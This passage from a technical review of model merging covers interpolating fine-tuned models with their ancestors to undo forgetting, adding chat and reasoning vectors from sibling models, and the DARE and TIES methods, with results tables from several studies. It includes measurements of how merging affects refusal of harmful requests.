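Blending added 29 cents to the cost and restored all the performance lost on the unrelated tests. Reasoning was at 98.6% instead of 100% because the Rust test uses different problems from the calibration set.

The blended model was also better at Rust than either model it came from. Fine-tuning had probably taught OpenThinker more Rust than its score of 57.3 suggests, but the model was now answering without reasoning first. An example from Apriel 15B, another of the four models in the study, shows how blending can combine the original's reasoning with the fine-tuned version's knowledge of Rust. When asked for a function that finds a position in a sorted list, the original Apriel reasoned its way to the right algorithm, but its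 code returned a type of number that Rust would not accept there. The fine-tuned version converted the number correctly but did no reasoning. The blended version reasoned, identified the type mismatch and added the conversion.

Most of OpenThinker's loss on the unrelated tests was in mathematics, where its score fell from 82.8 to 46.4, then rose to 83.7 after blending. To test whether the missing trace explained the whole loss, Feng and colleagues prevented the fine-tuned model from closing its trace during the first ten tokens. The mathematics score rose to 82.4 without any change to the weights, so the model could still do the mathematics. But forcing a trace lowered the Rust score to 43.2. In the version of OpenThinker fine-tuned on summaries, it raised the mathematics score only from 14.7 to 44.6, whereas blending raised it to 83.3.

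Stopping training early did not work well either. In five of the six cases where a model lost its reasoning, the reasoning rate fell below 90% within the first quarter of training, before the model had learned much. Models stopped at that point scored on average 7 points lower on Rust and 11 points lower on summaries than fully fine-tuned ones.

Across all four models, fine-tuning and blending raised the Rust score by an average of 5.6 points and the summary score by 2.6. The average score on the unrelated tests rose by 0.6 points after the Rust training and fell by 1.9 after the summary training. The blending method made little difference. On OpenThinker, SLERP gained 3.9 points on Rust, compared with 3.8 for ordinary interpolation. SLERP scored 1.7 points higher on the unrelated tests, but this may well be noise because the two models are so similar.

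The rule that a blended model must reason every time can be too strict. Fine-tuning raised the Rust score of Qwen R1-D 7B from 30.6 to 50.1 and lowered its score on the unrelated tests by only 2.4 points, although the model stopped reasoning on about a third of the Rust problems. Blending under the rule brought the Rust score down to 41.6, so the model kept just 56% of the gain. At α = 0.60, the blended model scored 44.2 and still reasoned on more than 99% of problems. A short round of extra training, in which the fine-tuned model learned from its ancestor's behaviour on unrelated instructions, gave a similar score of 44.1. I would not call the rule the best choice for this model, and anyone who cares mainly about Rust might reasonably use the fine-tuned model without repair.

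Olmo3 7B needed no blending. After fine-tuning it still reasoned on 100% of examples, so the search returned α = 1, which is the fine-tuned model. One explanation is that fine-tuning had hardly changed its weights, since the length of the change was about 15 in both main experiments. When Feng and colleagues raised the learning rate until the length reached 167, Olmo3's reasoning rate fell to about 86%. This can't be the full explanation, because OpenThinker lost all its reasoning at the learning rate that left Olmo3 unharmed.

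Olmo3 also shows that the rule can miss some forgetting. After the summary training, its score on following instructions fell from 43.3 to 36.5. Because the model was still reasoning, the search did not lower α, and the score did not recover. A loss of reasoning is a convenient warning sign for other kinds of forgetting, but tests on control tasks are still necessary.

### Robots in unfamiliar scenes

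Forgetting also affects generalist robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. People usually adapt one to a new task with a hundred or fewer demonstrations, which it tends to learn too literally. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces RETAIN, a method that blends the adapted policy with the original one.

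They taught a robot arm to wipe a whiteboard, from 50 demonstrations, and to put plates in a drying rack, from 100. All the demonstrations for a task came from a single setting. They then tested the arm in that setting and in others with different objects, backgrounds and camera positions. To choose α, they tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in one unfamiliar scene and used the best value in two further scenes. The best value was 0.5 in three of the four cases and 0.75 in the other.

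Ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded 70–80% of the time in the familiar setting but only 30–50% in unfamiliar ones, where RETAIN reached over 60% with the plates and nearly 80% with the whiteboard. These differences are large, but smaller ones would mean little because each evaluation had only ten trials, with partial credit for partly completed tasks.

Yadav and colleagues also tested the policies on 44 general real-world tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup. The tasks used 17 instructions, most of them with several arrangements of the objects. The blended policies did about as well as the original. They did best when the fine-tuning data included some of the original training data, so replaying old data and blending seem to complement each other.

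This kind of robot policy has a part that processes images, a language model and often a separate part that produces movements. In simulation, Yadav and colleagues gave each part its own α. The best setting left the image and movement parts fully fine-tuned and used α = 0.8 for the language model. On three simulated tasks, blending the language model alone worked about as well as blending everything. They did not repeat this comparison on the real robot.

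In unfamiliar scenes, blending improved more on fine-tuning alone when the ancestor had been trained on more data. Yadav and colleagues compared three ancestors, trained on 20,000 recorded episodes, on about 75,000, and on those 75,000 plus a larger private collection. In the familiar setting, the three gave similar results. This pattern makes sense if the blended model gets its flexibility from the ancestor, since a weak ancestor has little flexibility to contribute.

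Blending produced a policy different from every checkpoint along the way in fine-tuning. Successive changes to the weights pointed in quite different directions, so training followed a bent path, while interpolation follows the straight line between the two models. This may help explain why stopping early was no substitute for blending in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

### A model that names animals by their sounds

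NatureLM-audio is a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that identifies animals from recordings. It can give an animal's common name or its scientific name with 60–80% accuracy. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when it was asked for both names in one prompt, accuracy fell to 6% on a set of marine mammals and 12% on a set of birds. The model often gave only one name or started describing the animal's behaviour.

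With α at about 0.7, accuracy on the combined question rose to 45% for the marine mammals and 63% for the birds. Accuracy dropped sharply when α was below 0.5, because the model was losing its knowledge of animal sounds. The question requires both that knowledge and the ability to follow an unfamiliar instruction, which is why a blend could beat both original models.

Because NatureLM-audio is an adapter on top of Llama, nobody has to average any weights to make these blends. For an adapted matrix W0 + sBA, interpolation gives

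(1 − α)W0 + α(W0 + sBA) = W0 + αsBA

which is the same as multiplying the adapter's scale by α.

The best α depends on the question, even for a single model. Marincione and colleagues also asked the model to name species from families absent from the training data, with 40 possible answers listed in the prompt. Blending raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.09 to 0.28. In a simpler version with two possible answers, the original NatureLM-audio rarely confused the two species but often gave an answer not on the list. Those invalid answers disappeared as α fell, and the best α was about 0.4.

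### Forgetting too severe to blend away

Blending failed on a model for recommending products. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a small general model, to predict a shopper's next purchase. Each product was a code made of four new tokens, so the task had little to do with ordinary language. The model's average on eight language tests fell from 35.7 to 15.5, roughly the score from guessing. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps. No value of α gave a model that was good at both language and recommendations.

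ORBIT therefore blends during training. After each step, it measures the share of weights that have changed sign since the start. When that share passes a limit, such as 0.7%, it averages the current weights with the ancestor's and continues training from the result. With a 0.7% limit, the model averaged 28.9 on the language tests, avoiding about two thirds of the loss. The correct product was among its top ten guesses 2.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the larger Gemma3-4B, ORBIT avoided 78% of the language loss and kept 71% of the recommendation score.

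The comparison with blending afterwards is not entirely fair, because ordinary fine-tuning used a peak learning rate of 0.02 and the ORBIT runs used 0.001. Part of ORBIT's benefit may come from the lower learning rate. ORBIT also can't help someone who has only the finished model. *HyperRepair* (2026) is designed for that situation, and adds a separate repair pathway instead of changing the specialised weights.

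### Goedel-Prover-V2

Goedel-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a general model, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Qwen3-32B is good at function calling, which means writing a request that another program can carry out, such as a database search. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, found that the prover's accuracy on a standard function-calling test was much lower, at 4.6% compared with 89.4% for Qwen3-32B.

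The first attempt to restore tool use used SLERP to make a series of models, from the pure prover to pure Qwen in steps of 10%. Each model received Lean problems and an instruction to use a search tool. As Qwen's share rose, the models began to make valid tool calls but became much worse at proving theorems, and no blend was good at both.

The prover's developers had used blending more successfully for a different purpose, which was to get more varied proofs. After a later stage of reinforcement learning, they averaged the model with its base model. According to *Goedel-Prover-V2*, this lowered the chance that a single attempt would succeed but, up to a point, raised the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts.

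Chung and colleagues then tried a small amount of training. They needed examples that combined tool use with correct proofs, which neither model could produce alone, so they had Qwen search a library of known theorems and the prover write a proof using what Qwen found. The researchers kept only proofs that passed Lean's check and used at least one of the theorems found. This gave 18,000 examples, or traces. They selected 100, favouring those with varied searches and good use of the results.

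The table shows the effect of training the prover on those 100 traces. On the two proof tests, ProofNet and miniF2F, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds.

| Percent correct | Qwen3-32B | Prover | Prover + 100 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 |
| Making no call when no tool fits | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 |
| Tool use over several turns | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
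| ProofNet | 13.4 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| miniF2F | 14.3 | 84.0 | 82.0 |

The model regained 93% of the function-calling performance it had lost, although every trace used the same Lean search tool and the test covers areas such as weather services and file systems. On the proof tests, it solved eight more of ProofNet's 186 problems and five fewer of miniF2F's 244. Much of the ProofNet gain came from the search tool. In 36 of the 48 ProofNet problems the model solved, a successful proof used a theorem that had never appeared in the prover's output without the tool. A version of the prover that had also been trained with reinforcement learning likewise rose from 22.6% to 26.9% on ProofNet and fell from 87.7% to 83.2% on miniF2F.

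The procedure took more computation than the figure of 100 examples suggests. The training updated all of the model's weights on 32 H100 processors and went through the 100 traces 128 times, for a total of 12,800 example passes. Selecting the traces also required generating thousands of others. Even so, this was very little compared with the original specialisation, which used 1.8 million examples.

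The recovery was also uneven. When no tool was suitable, the retrained model still called one in most cases, probably because every trace it was trained on contained a tool call. The prover scored 95.8% on that test only because it hardly ever called a tool. Tool use over several turns recovered only 28% of its loss. Training on 1,000 traces raised the multi-turn score to 27.5%, but with 18,000 traces the score was only 9.5%.

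Chung and colleagues conclude that specialisation had suppressed the ability to use tools without erasing it. They give three reasons. Recovery levelled off at about 100 traces, whereas a model learning from scratch should keep improving with more data. The ability also carried over to new tools and a new format. In the blending experiment, models mentioned tools well before they could call them correctly.

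The transfer to new tools is the strongest evidence, because examples of one search tool could hardly teach a model to use dozens of others. The change of format was smaller than it sounds, since the training prompt already asked for calls in JSON, the test's format, inside a pair of tags. The levelling-off is weaker evidence, because the run with 100 traces repeated them often enough to involve about as much training as the larger runs. A useful control would be to train, on the same 100 traces, a comparable model that had never learned to use tools, but Chung and colleagues report no such experiment. For single function calls, suppression is still the much more likely explanation. For tool use over several turns, the results are consistent with either a real loss of ability or training on the wrong kind of traces.

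A failed blend is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost an ability. Reducing the prover's specialisation enough to bring back tool calling also removed much of its skill at proving. Training could change the weights in other directions, and it restored most of the tool calling with little loss of proving skill. Training might also restore the language abilities of Verma and colleagues' recommendation model. No value of α brought those abilities back while preserving the model's new skill, but they did not test a short round of training on ordinary text.

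## Adding chat and reasoning abilities from a sibling model

Blending a specialised model with its ancestor can only weaken the specialisation. A sibling, which somebody trained from the same ancestor for conversation or step-by-step reasoning, can supply the missing ability while the specialised task vector stays at full strength. The procedure is to subtract the ancestor from the sibling, multiply the difference τ by λ, and add the result to the specialised model:

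θ_new = θS + λτ

It makes sense to start with λ = 1 and try a smaller value if tests show that the specialised skill has suffered.

Averaging the specialised model with the sibling looks similar but gives a different model. If β is the sibling's share, the average is

(1 − β)θS + βθ_sibling = θ0 + (1 − β)τS + βτ

so every increase in the chat training costs an equal share of the specialisation. Addition gives θ0 + τS + λτ, which keeps all of τS. In the four-weight example from the first section, the specialised model (3, 0, 2, 1) and the chat sibling (2, 3, 0, 4) average to (2.5, 1.5, 1, 2.5), which contains half of each task vector. Addition gave (3, 2, 2, 2), which contains both in full. The average does have one advantage, which is that it stays between two models that work. Addition usually moves the weights further from the ancestor than either round of training did, and nobody has trained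 the network to work there.

### The chat vector

*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure. At the time, most open models were much better in English than in other languages. A developer could continue pretraining Llama 2 on Chinese text, but then had to repeat the chat training in Chinese. Part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs many human judgements about which answers are better. Meta had released both the pretrained Llama 2 and its conversational version, Llama-2-chat, so subtracting the pretrained weights from the chat weights gave all the changes made by Meta's chat training.

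Huang and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the chat vector with λ = 1. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on about 80,000 Chinese prompts with answers from GPT-4. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 open-ended questions on a scale of 0 to 10, with its own answers counting as 10.

| How the 13B model was made | Chat score in Chinese |
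|---|---|
| Llama 2, Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.13 |
| Llama 2, Chinese pretraining, chat vector | 7.03 |
| Llama 2, Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.37 |
| Llama-2-chat, Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.46 |

The last two models combine the same three kinds of training in a different order. The one with Meta's chat training added at the end scored 0.9 points higher than the one that started with it, apparently because the Chinese training overwrote some of the chat training when that came first. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), which calls the chat vector an "instruction residual", reports a similar pattern for Llama 3. With 500 million new tokens, pretraining the base model further and then adding the residual scored 4 points higher on average than pretraining the instruction-trained model further. With a billion, the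 advantage grew to 5 points. *Mortgage Language Model* (2025) applies the same technique to a model for home loans.

Huang and colleagues also asked some 7B models the same questions in English. Llama-2-chat scored 7.91 in English and 5.23 in Chinese, while a model with Chinese pretraining and Chinese fine-tuning scored 1.64 and 6.33. A model with the same Chinese pretraining, but the chat vector instead of fine-tuning, scored 7.04 and 6.58. It had the highest Chinese score of the three and achieved most of Llama-2-chat's score in English. Huang and colleagues attribute the 1.64 to forgetting, but that model came from the pretrained Llama 2 and had never had Meta's chat training, so the gap between 7.91 and 1.64 doesn't measure how much any one model forgot.

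Their evidence on factual knowledge is weaker. On a multiple-choice test in Traditional Chinese, accuracy was 25.9% before adding the chat vector and 26.9% afterwards. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so the test could hardly have revealed a loss.

The chat vector also seemed to help with conversations of several turns, even though the Chinese fine-tuning data contained only single questions and answers. In one example, a user asked the models to remember a phrase and later asked for it. Llama-2-chat could not recall the phrase after further training on Chinese data, but the model with the chat vector could. This is only one conversation, but it is what one would expect if the vector adds abilities that the Chinese data did not cover.

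### The safety training in a chat vector

Meta's chat training also taught Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, and the subtraction cannot separate this from the other effects of that training. Huang and colleagues gave the 13B models 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the answers were safe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| How the 13B model was made | Insults | Crime | Average of all seven |
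|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning | 66.0 | 37.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama-2-chat, Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning | 13.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2, Chinese pretraining, chat vector | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2, Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model removed about five sixths of the unsafe answers. In another test, the models continued passages that tend to provoke offensive text, and an automatic rater scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. In the model with Chinese pretraining, the chat vector lowered the average score from 0.16 to 0.07, compared with 0.09 after fine-tuning. Llama 2's safety training was mostly in English, so much of its effect evidently carries over to Chinese. Other researchers have since made vectors from safety training alone, which the next section covers.

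### When full strength is too much and half is too little

The chat vector also brought in a habit that nobody wanted. On Chinese-LLaMA 13B, a model that other developers had pretrained further on Chinese, full strength gave good answers that were often in English. Huang and colleagues tried halving λ, with and without fine-tuning the model first. (The fine-tuned version is Chinese-Alpaca 13B, from the same developers.)

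| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Chat score | Chinese answers to chat questions | Chinese answers to safety prompts | Unsafe answers, average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With λ = 1 | 7.07 | 65.0% | 20.9% | 0.7% |
| With λ = 0.5 | 4.61 | 100% | 99.9% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no vector | 7.58 | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | 7.86 | 66.3% | 48.1% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.5 | 7.89 | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |

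Without fine-tuning, neither value of λ gave a usable Chinese assistant. At λ = 1, about four in five answers to the safety prompts were not in Chinese. At λ = 0.5, the model answered in Chinese but followed instructions much less well and gave many more unsafe answers. A value between them, such as 0.7, might have worked better, but results are reported only for these two.

Fine-tuning resolved the conflict only with the smaller λ, which halved the chat vector. That was enough because the fine-tuned model could already converse in Chinese. With the full vector, more than half of its answers to safety prompts were still in the wrong language. The half-strength vector produced the best model, but it raised the chat score by only 0.3 points from the 7.58 achieved by fine-tuning alone. For anyone with their own fine-tuning data, the safety improvement may be a better reason to add the vector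 than the chat score.

GPT-4's marks barely reflected the language problem, since a model that answered a third of the questions in the wrong language still scored 7.07. A separate language-detection program found the problem. This is a good reason to test directly for any habit of the sibling that the specialised model should not acquire.

### Other languages and a different vocabulary

The Traditional Chinese model scored 7.03 with Meta's chat vector, and 6.85 and 7.28 with chat vectors from two other conversational versions of Llama 2. The procedure also worked in Korean. A Korean Llama 2 scored 6.08 with Meta's chat vector, while a fine-tuned version scored 4.15.

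Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model, descends from Mistral 7B but has a larger vocabulary, so its embedding layer and its output layer, which turns numbers back into tokens, differ in shape from Mistral's. Huang and colleagues added Mistral's chat vector to all the other layers, with λ = 0.5. The result scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze-Instruct, the developers' own chat version. Most of a chat vector's effect must therefore come from the layers between the embedding and output layers, and a mismatch in vocabulary size does not necessarily prevent a transfer.

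### Averaging with a sibling

Some later work averages a specialised model with a sibling. NVIDIA made ChipNeMo by training Llama 2 70B on 24 billion tokens of chip-design documents and code. The model was good at its subject but poor at following instructions. *ChipAlign* (Deng, Bai and Ren, 2024) combined it with Llama-2-70B-Chat by scaling the weight matrices to length 1, applying SLERP, and scaling the result back to a length between those of the originals. The merge used a share of 0.6 for ChipNeMo and took 43 minutes on an ordinary processor.

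| Model | Prompts with all instructions followed | Engineers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 43.2% | 57.0 |
| ChipNeMo | 27.9% | 66.8 |
| ChipAlign | 54.3% | 74.3 |

On multiple-choice questions about circuits, bugs and design scripts, ChipAlign did about as well as ChipNeMo. The engineers' questions came with reference material and instructions on how to use it, so they tested both knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. There were only 39 of them, and GPT-4 graded the answers. More surprisingly, ChipAlign followed instructions better than the chat model. Deng and colleagues suggest that ChipNeMo's own, smaller round of instruction training complemented Meta's.

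Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did the same for medicine in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*. Their clinical model, GatorTronLlama, is the base Llama 3.1 8B further pretrained on 282 billion tokens of medical literature, guidelines and hospital notes. It scored 22.4% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 52.5% for Llama 3.1 Instruct. A SLERP merge of the two with a 0.7 share for Instruct scored 51.7%, a recovery of 0.97 by the formula in the second section. The merged model averaged 69.7% on medical questions, slightly above the clinical model's 69.0%.

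Merging was unlikely to lower the medical scores much, however, because Llama 3.1 Instruct averaged 68.5% on the same questions without clinical training. The clinical model's advantage may lie in reading and writing hospital documents rather than in answering exam-style questions, so Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on five writing tasks, such as summarising X-ray reports. A SLERP merge with a 0.4 share for Instruct came first on all five, usually by a small margin. With 64 training examples, it summarised X-ray reports as well as the clinical model did with 256.

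The test format may have lowered the instruction-following scores in this study. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 80.5% on IFEval in the tests by Lin and colleagues but only 52.5% here, probably because the prompts or the scoring differed. The models can still be compared with each other if all of them were at the same disadvantage, but the absolute scores are not a good guide to how well the merged model can follow instructions.

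Lyu and colleagues produced nine merged models in 40 minutes, whereas instruction training on about 410,000 medical examples took 18 hours and 20 minutes on the same processor. Averaging and addition are so quick that it makes sense to try both. They differ most in how much of the specialisation they give up. The best merge for following instructions kept only 0.3 of the clinical task vector, while addition would have kept all of it. This loss mattered little for this model, but it could matter a great deal for a model whose specialised skill the sibling lacks.

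### DARE: thinning a task vector

Two task vectors can interfere when both change the same weight. One way to reduce the overlap is to discard most of the entries in a vector, which sounds destructive but often does little harm. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, call their version DARE, for "drop and rescale":

1. Choose a drop rate p, such as 0.9.
2. Set each entry of the task vector to zero with probability p, at random.
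3. Divide the surviving entries by 1 − p.
4. Use the thinned vector in the usual sum.

With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.001 has a nine in ten chance of becoming 0 and a one in ten chance of becoming 0.01, so on average it is still 0.001. If Δh is the change that the full task vector makes to a neuron's output, the expected change after thinning is

(1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) × Δh = Δh

Each neuron adds up thousands of products, so the random errors in them largely cancel out. The division in step 3, which rescales the remaining entries, is essential. When Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the entries from WizardMath 7B, a mathematics model, and rescaled the rest, its internal activity stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68. Larger models can lose more entries. The 70B WizardMath still worked well with 99% of its entries dropped,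 while the 7B and 13B versions did not.

DARE's effect on a merge can be small. WizardLM 13B, a conversational model, scored 2.2% on school mathematics, and WizardMath 13B scored 64.2%. Adding their task vectors without DARE gave a model that scored 66.3% in mathematics and did about as well as WizardLM in conversation. With DARE, the mathematics score was the same and the conversation score rose by less than half a point.

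Yu and colleagues conclude that DARE works when the entries in the difference between a model's weights and its ancestor's stay within about 0.002. One of their examples is WizardCoder-Python 13B, which descends from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with 500 billion tokens of further training on code. When they treated Llama 2 as the ancestor and dropped only 10% of the difference, the share of programming problems solved fell from 63.4% to zero. Many entries in that difference were above 0.01, whereas the entries in the difference from Code Llama were usually below 0.0002. These results suggest checking the size of the entries before thinning. For a specialised model with billions of tokens of further pretraining, it is probably best to thin only the sibling's vector.

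Large weight changes also cause problems for other operations. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) reports that interpolation still works well after long fine-tuning, but that interpolated models perform very badly after changes on the scale of pretraining.

### TIES: choosing between opposite changes

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) deals with conflicts in which one task vector raises a weight and another lowers it. The method has three steps, shown here on the four-weight example, where the specialised task vector is (1, −1, 2, −2) and the chat vector is (0, 2, 0, 1).

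1. Trim: in each vector, keep the largest entries and set the rest to zero. The usual setting is to keep the largest 20%. Keeping half in this tiny example gives (0, 0, 2, −2) and (0, 2, 0, 1).
2. Choose signs: for each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total. The fourth weight has −2 + 1 = −1, so its sign is negative.
3. Merge: for each weight, average the nonzero entries that have the chosen sign and ignore the others. This gives (0, 2, 2, −2).

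Adding the result to the ancestor gives (2, 3, 2, 1), whereas plain addition gave (3, 2, 2, 2). The chat vector now has its full effect on the second weight, and the specialised vector on the fourth. With only two vectors, choosing signs means keeping the larger entry where their signs conflict.

Across eleven tasks, Yadav, Tam and colleagues found that models trimmed to the largest 20% of their entries did about as well as models that kept all of them. When they merged several versions of T5-Large, an older language model, TIES averaged 76.9, compared with 73.3 for task arithmetic and 88.8 for the separate fine-tuned models. On the smaller T5-Base, with default settings, TIES scored 69.7, below the 73.2 for task arithmetic.

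In the test with WizardLM and WizardMath, TIES did much worse than plain addition. The model merged with TIES scored 15.8% on school mathematics, or 36.2% when DARE thinned the vectors first. Plain addition was also the most reliable method in the tests by Hitit and colleagues. It is therefore reasonable to try plain addition first, then TIES if tests show a conflict that a smaller λ doesn't fix.

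Merging tools also let a user run TIES with the specialised model as the base and a single task vector. TIES then has no signs to choose between, as *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes about its own merges of image-and-text models with language models. Such a merge just adds a trimmed vector to the specialised model and does nothing about conflicts with the specialisation.

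### Reasoning vectors

The same subtraction can give a reasoning vector if someone has trained a sibling model to reason. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of a 32B Qwen model from those of s1-32B, a descendant trained to reason on about 1,000 worked examples. They added the difference to EZO, a Japanese version of the same Qwen model, and tested the result on 30 competition mathematics problems from 2024, in the original English and in Japanese.

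| Problems solved, out of 30 | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| s1-32B, the reasoning model | 9 | 14 |
| EZO | 4 | 7 |
| EZO, λ = 0.25 | 6 | 8 |
| EZO, λ = 0.5 | 7 | 13 |
| EZO, λ = 0.75 | 10 | 15 |
| EZO, λ = 1 | 10 | 16 |

The steady rise with λ in both languages is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a single run on 30 problems, and a response counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. Oguchi and colleagues call this marking rule a temporary solution. The answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and reasoning models write long responses full of numbers, so some of the added successes could be accidental.

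A reasoning model has usually learned other things during its training, such as facts and formats. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate the reasoning by subtracting one sibling from another. Both siblings had trained on the same school mathematics problems, one by imitating worked solutions and the other with additional reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers:

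τ_reason = θ_RL − θ_imitation

The subtraction should cancel what the two have in common. Adding this vector to Qwen2.5-Instruct with λ = 1 raised the school mathematics score from 45.1% to 47.7% in the 1.5B model and from 55.3% to 58.9% in the 7B model. Subtracting it from the 1.5B model lowered the score to 33.4%.

These gains are small and again come from single runs. The headline figures are larger because the prompt also included the instruction "Think step by step", which brings the 1.5B model to 50.0%. Zbeeb and colleagues did not give the unmodified model that instruction, so it is impossible to tell how much of the extra gain comes from the vector. The most striking result is on BigBenchHard, a set of difficult puzzles, where the 1.5B model rose from 6.7% to 16.9% without the instruction. A score as low as 6.7% suggests that the original model often gave answers in the wrong format,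 so some of the improvement may come from better formatting. The 7B model's score on the same test rose by less than one point.

### A Thai model that reasons

*Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of adding reasoning to a specialised model. It combined weight arithmetic with a short round of training. The specialised model was Typhoon2 70B, a Thai version of Llama 3.1. The reasoning model was DeepSeek R1 70B Distill, a Llama model trained on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces by the much larger DeepSeek R1. The distilled model reasoned well but often mixed other languages into its Thai.

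The researchers first trained Typhoon2 with a low-rank adapter on about 24,000 reasoning examples, 17,000 in English and the rest with Thai questions and answers. This took up to 15 hours on four H100 processors, which would cost up to $120 at $2 per processor-hour. They then combined the trained Typhoon2 with DeepSeek's model by a weighted average of task vectors thinned with DARE. The $120 does not include the experiments that led to this recipe or the cost of making either original model.

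The table shows the contribution of each step separately. "Proper Thai" is the share of 500 answers written mainly in Thai, with no other language except English mixed in. The competition problems are the same 30 that Oguchi and colleagues used, and the average covers twelve measures.

| 70B model | Proper Thai | Writes a reasoning trace | Competition problems, English | Competition problems, Thai | Average |
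|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon2 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 19.0 | 84.2 | 63.3 | 40.0 | 67.8 |
| Training only | 98.6 | 97.7 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 59.0 |
| Arithmetic only | 90.8 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 20.0 | 63.9 |
| Training, then arithmetic | 96.0 | 99.9 | 63.3 | 46.6 | 76.5 |

Training alone taught Typhoon2 to write reasoning traces almost every time, but it still solved only three of the 30 problems in English, the same as before. Arithmetic alone transferred much of the reasoning skill, but the model wrote a trace only 65% of the time and was much weaker in Thai than in English. Combining the two steps worked better than either alone on most measures, including the average. Pipatanakul and colleagues designed the training to bring the two models' internal representations closer together before the merge. The result is consistent with that aim, although they did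 not measure the representations directly. The same recipe raised the average of Sealion 70B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, from 52.8 to 74.6.

### Ratios by layer

Pipatanakul and colleagues first tried a ratio that gave DeepSeek's model a 75% share in all 80 layers. The merged model reasoned well, but only 59.8% of its answers were in proper Thai. They then kept the 75% share up to layer 53 and reduced it steadily to 12.5% at the last layer. This raised the proportion of answers in proper Thai to 87.6% and the average over all measures from 72.3 to 72.9. The score on the Thai competition problems fell from 50% to 40%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Better training data later raised the proportion of answers in proper Thai to its final 96.0%.

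Their explanation is that the early and middle layers do most of the comprehension and abstract thinking, while the last layers put the result into words. The experiment supports this only in part, because the new ratio also raised Typhoon2's overall share, cutting DeepSeek's average across the layers from 75% to about 64%. That change alone might explain some of the improvement in Thai. A merge with DeepSeek's share set to 64% in every layer would have tested this.

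In general, a ratio by layer replaces the single coefficient with one per layer:

θ_new = θ0 + λ_l τ_l for each layer l

*Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) uses this form to shorten a reasoning model's answers without making them worse. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) also varies the ratio by layer when it blends medical models with the instruction-trained models they came from.

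An 80-layer model has too many possible combinations of layer coefficients to test one by one. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (Xia, 2026) sets each layer's coefficient automatically from its Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions react to small changes in that layer's weights. The measurement uses random tokens, so it needs no data from the task. In a 1.5B model, combining the method with TIES made responses 92.6% shorter than the reasoning model's and gave an average accuracy of 47.3%, compared with 43.3% for an earlier layer-by-layer method. The paper also shows that a model's output does not change in proportion to the coefficient in such merges, so good results at λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8 do not guarantee a good result at λ = 0.6.

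### When a merge destroys the model

Merging a reasoning model with a specialist can go badly wrong. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained to refuse harmful requests. The table gives scores on school mathematics and the 2024 competition problems, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

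| Model | School mathematics | Competition problems | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 69.4 | 13.3 | 8% |
| Reasoning model | 87.2 | 60.0 | 46% |
| Average of the two | 50.4 | 0.0 | 31% |
| Task arithmetic | 62.2 | 6.7 | 40% |
| TIES | 0.8 | 6.7 | 2% |
| DARE | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0% |
| ReasonAny | 86.3 | 33.3 | 8% |

DARE's model scores as the safest in the last column because its output was gibberish, none of which the detection program classified as harmful. A merged model's safety score therefore means little unless its general ability is also tested.

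ReasonAny tries to avoid the collapse by adding only a small part of each task vector:

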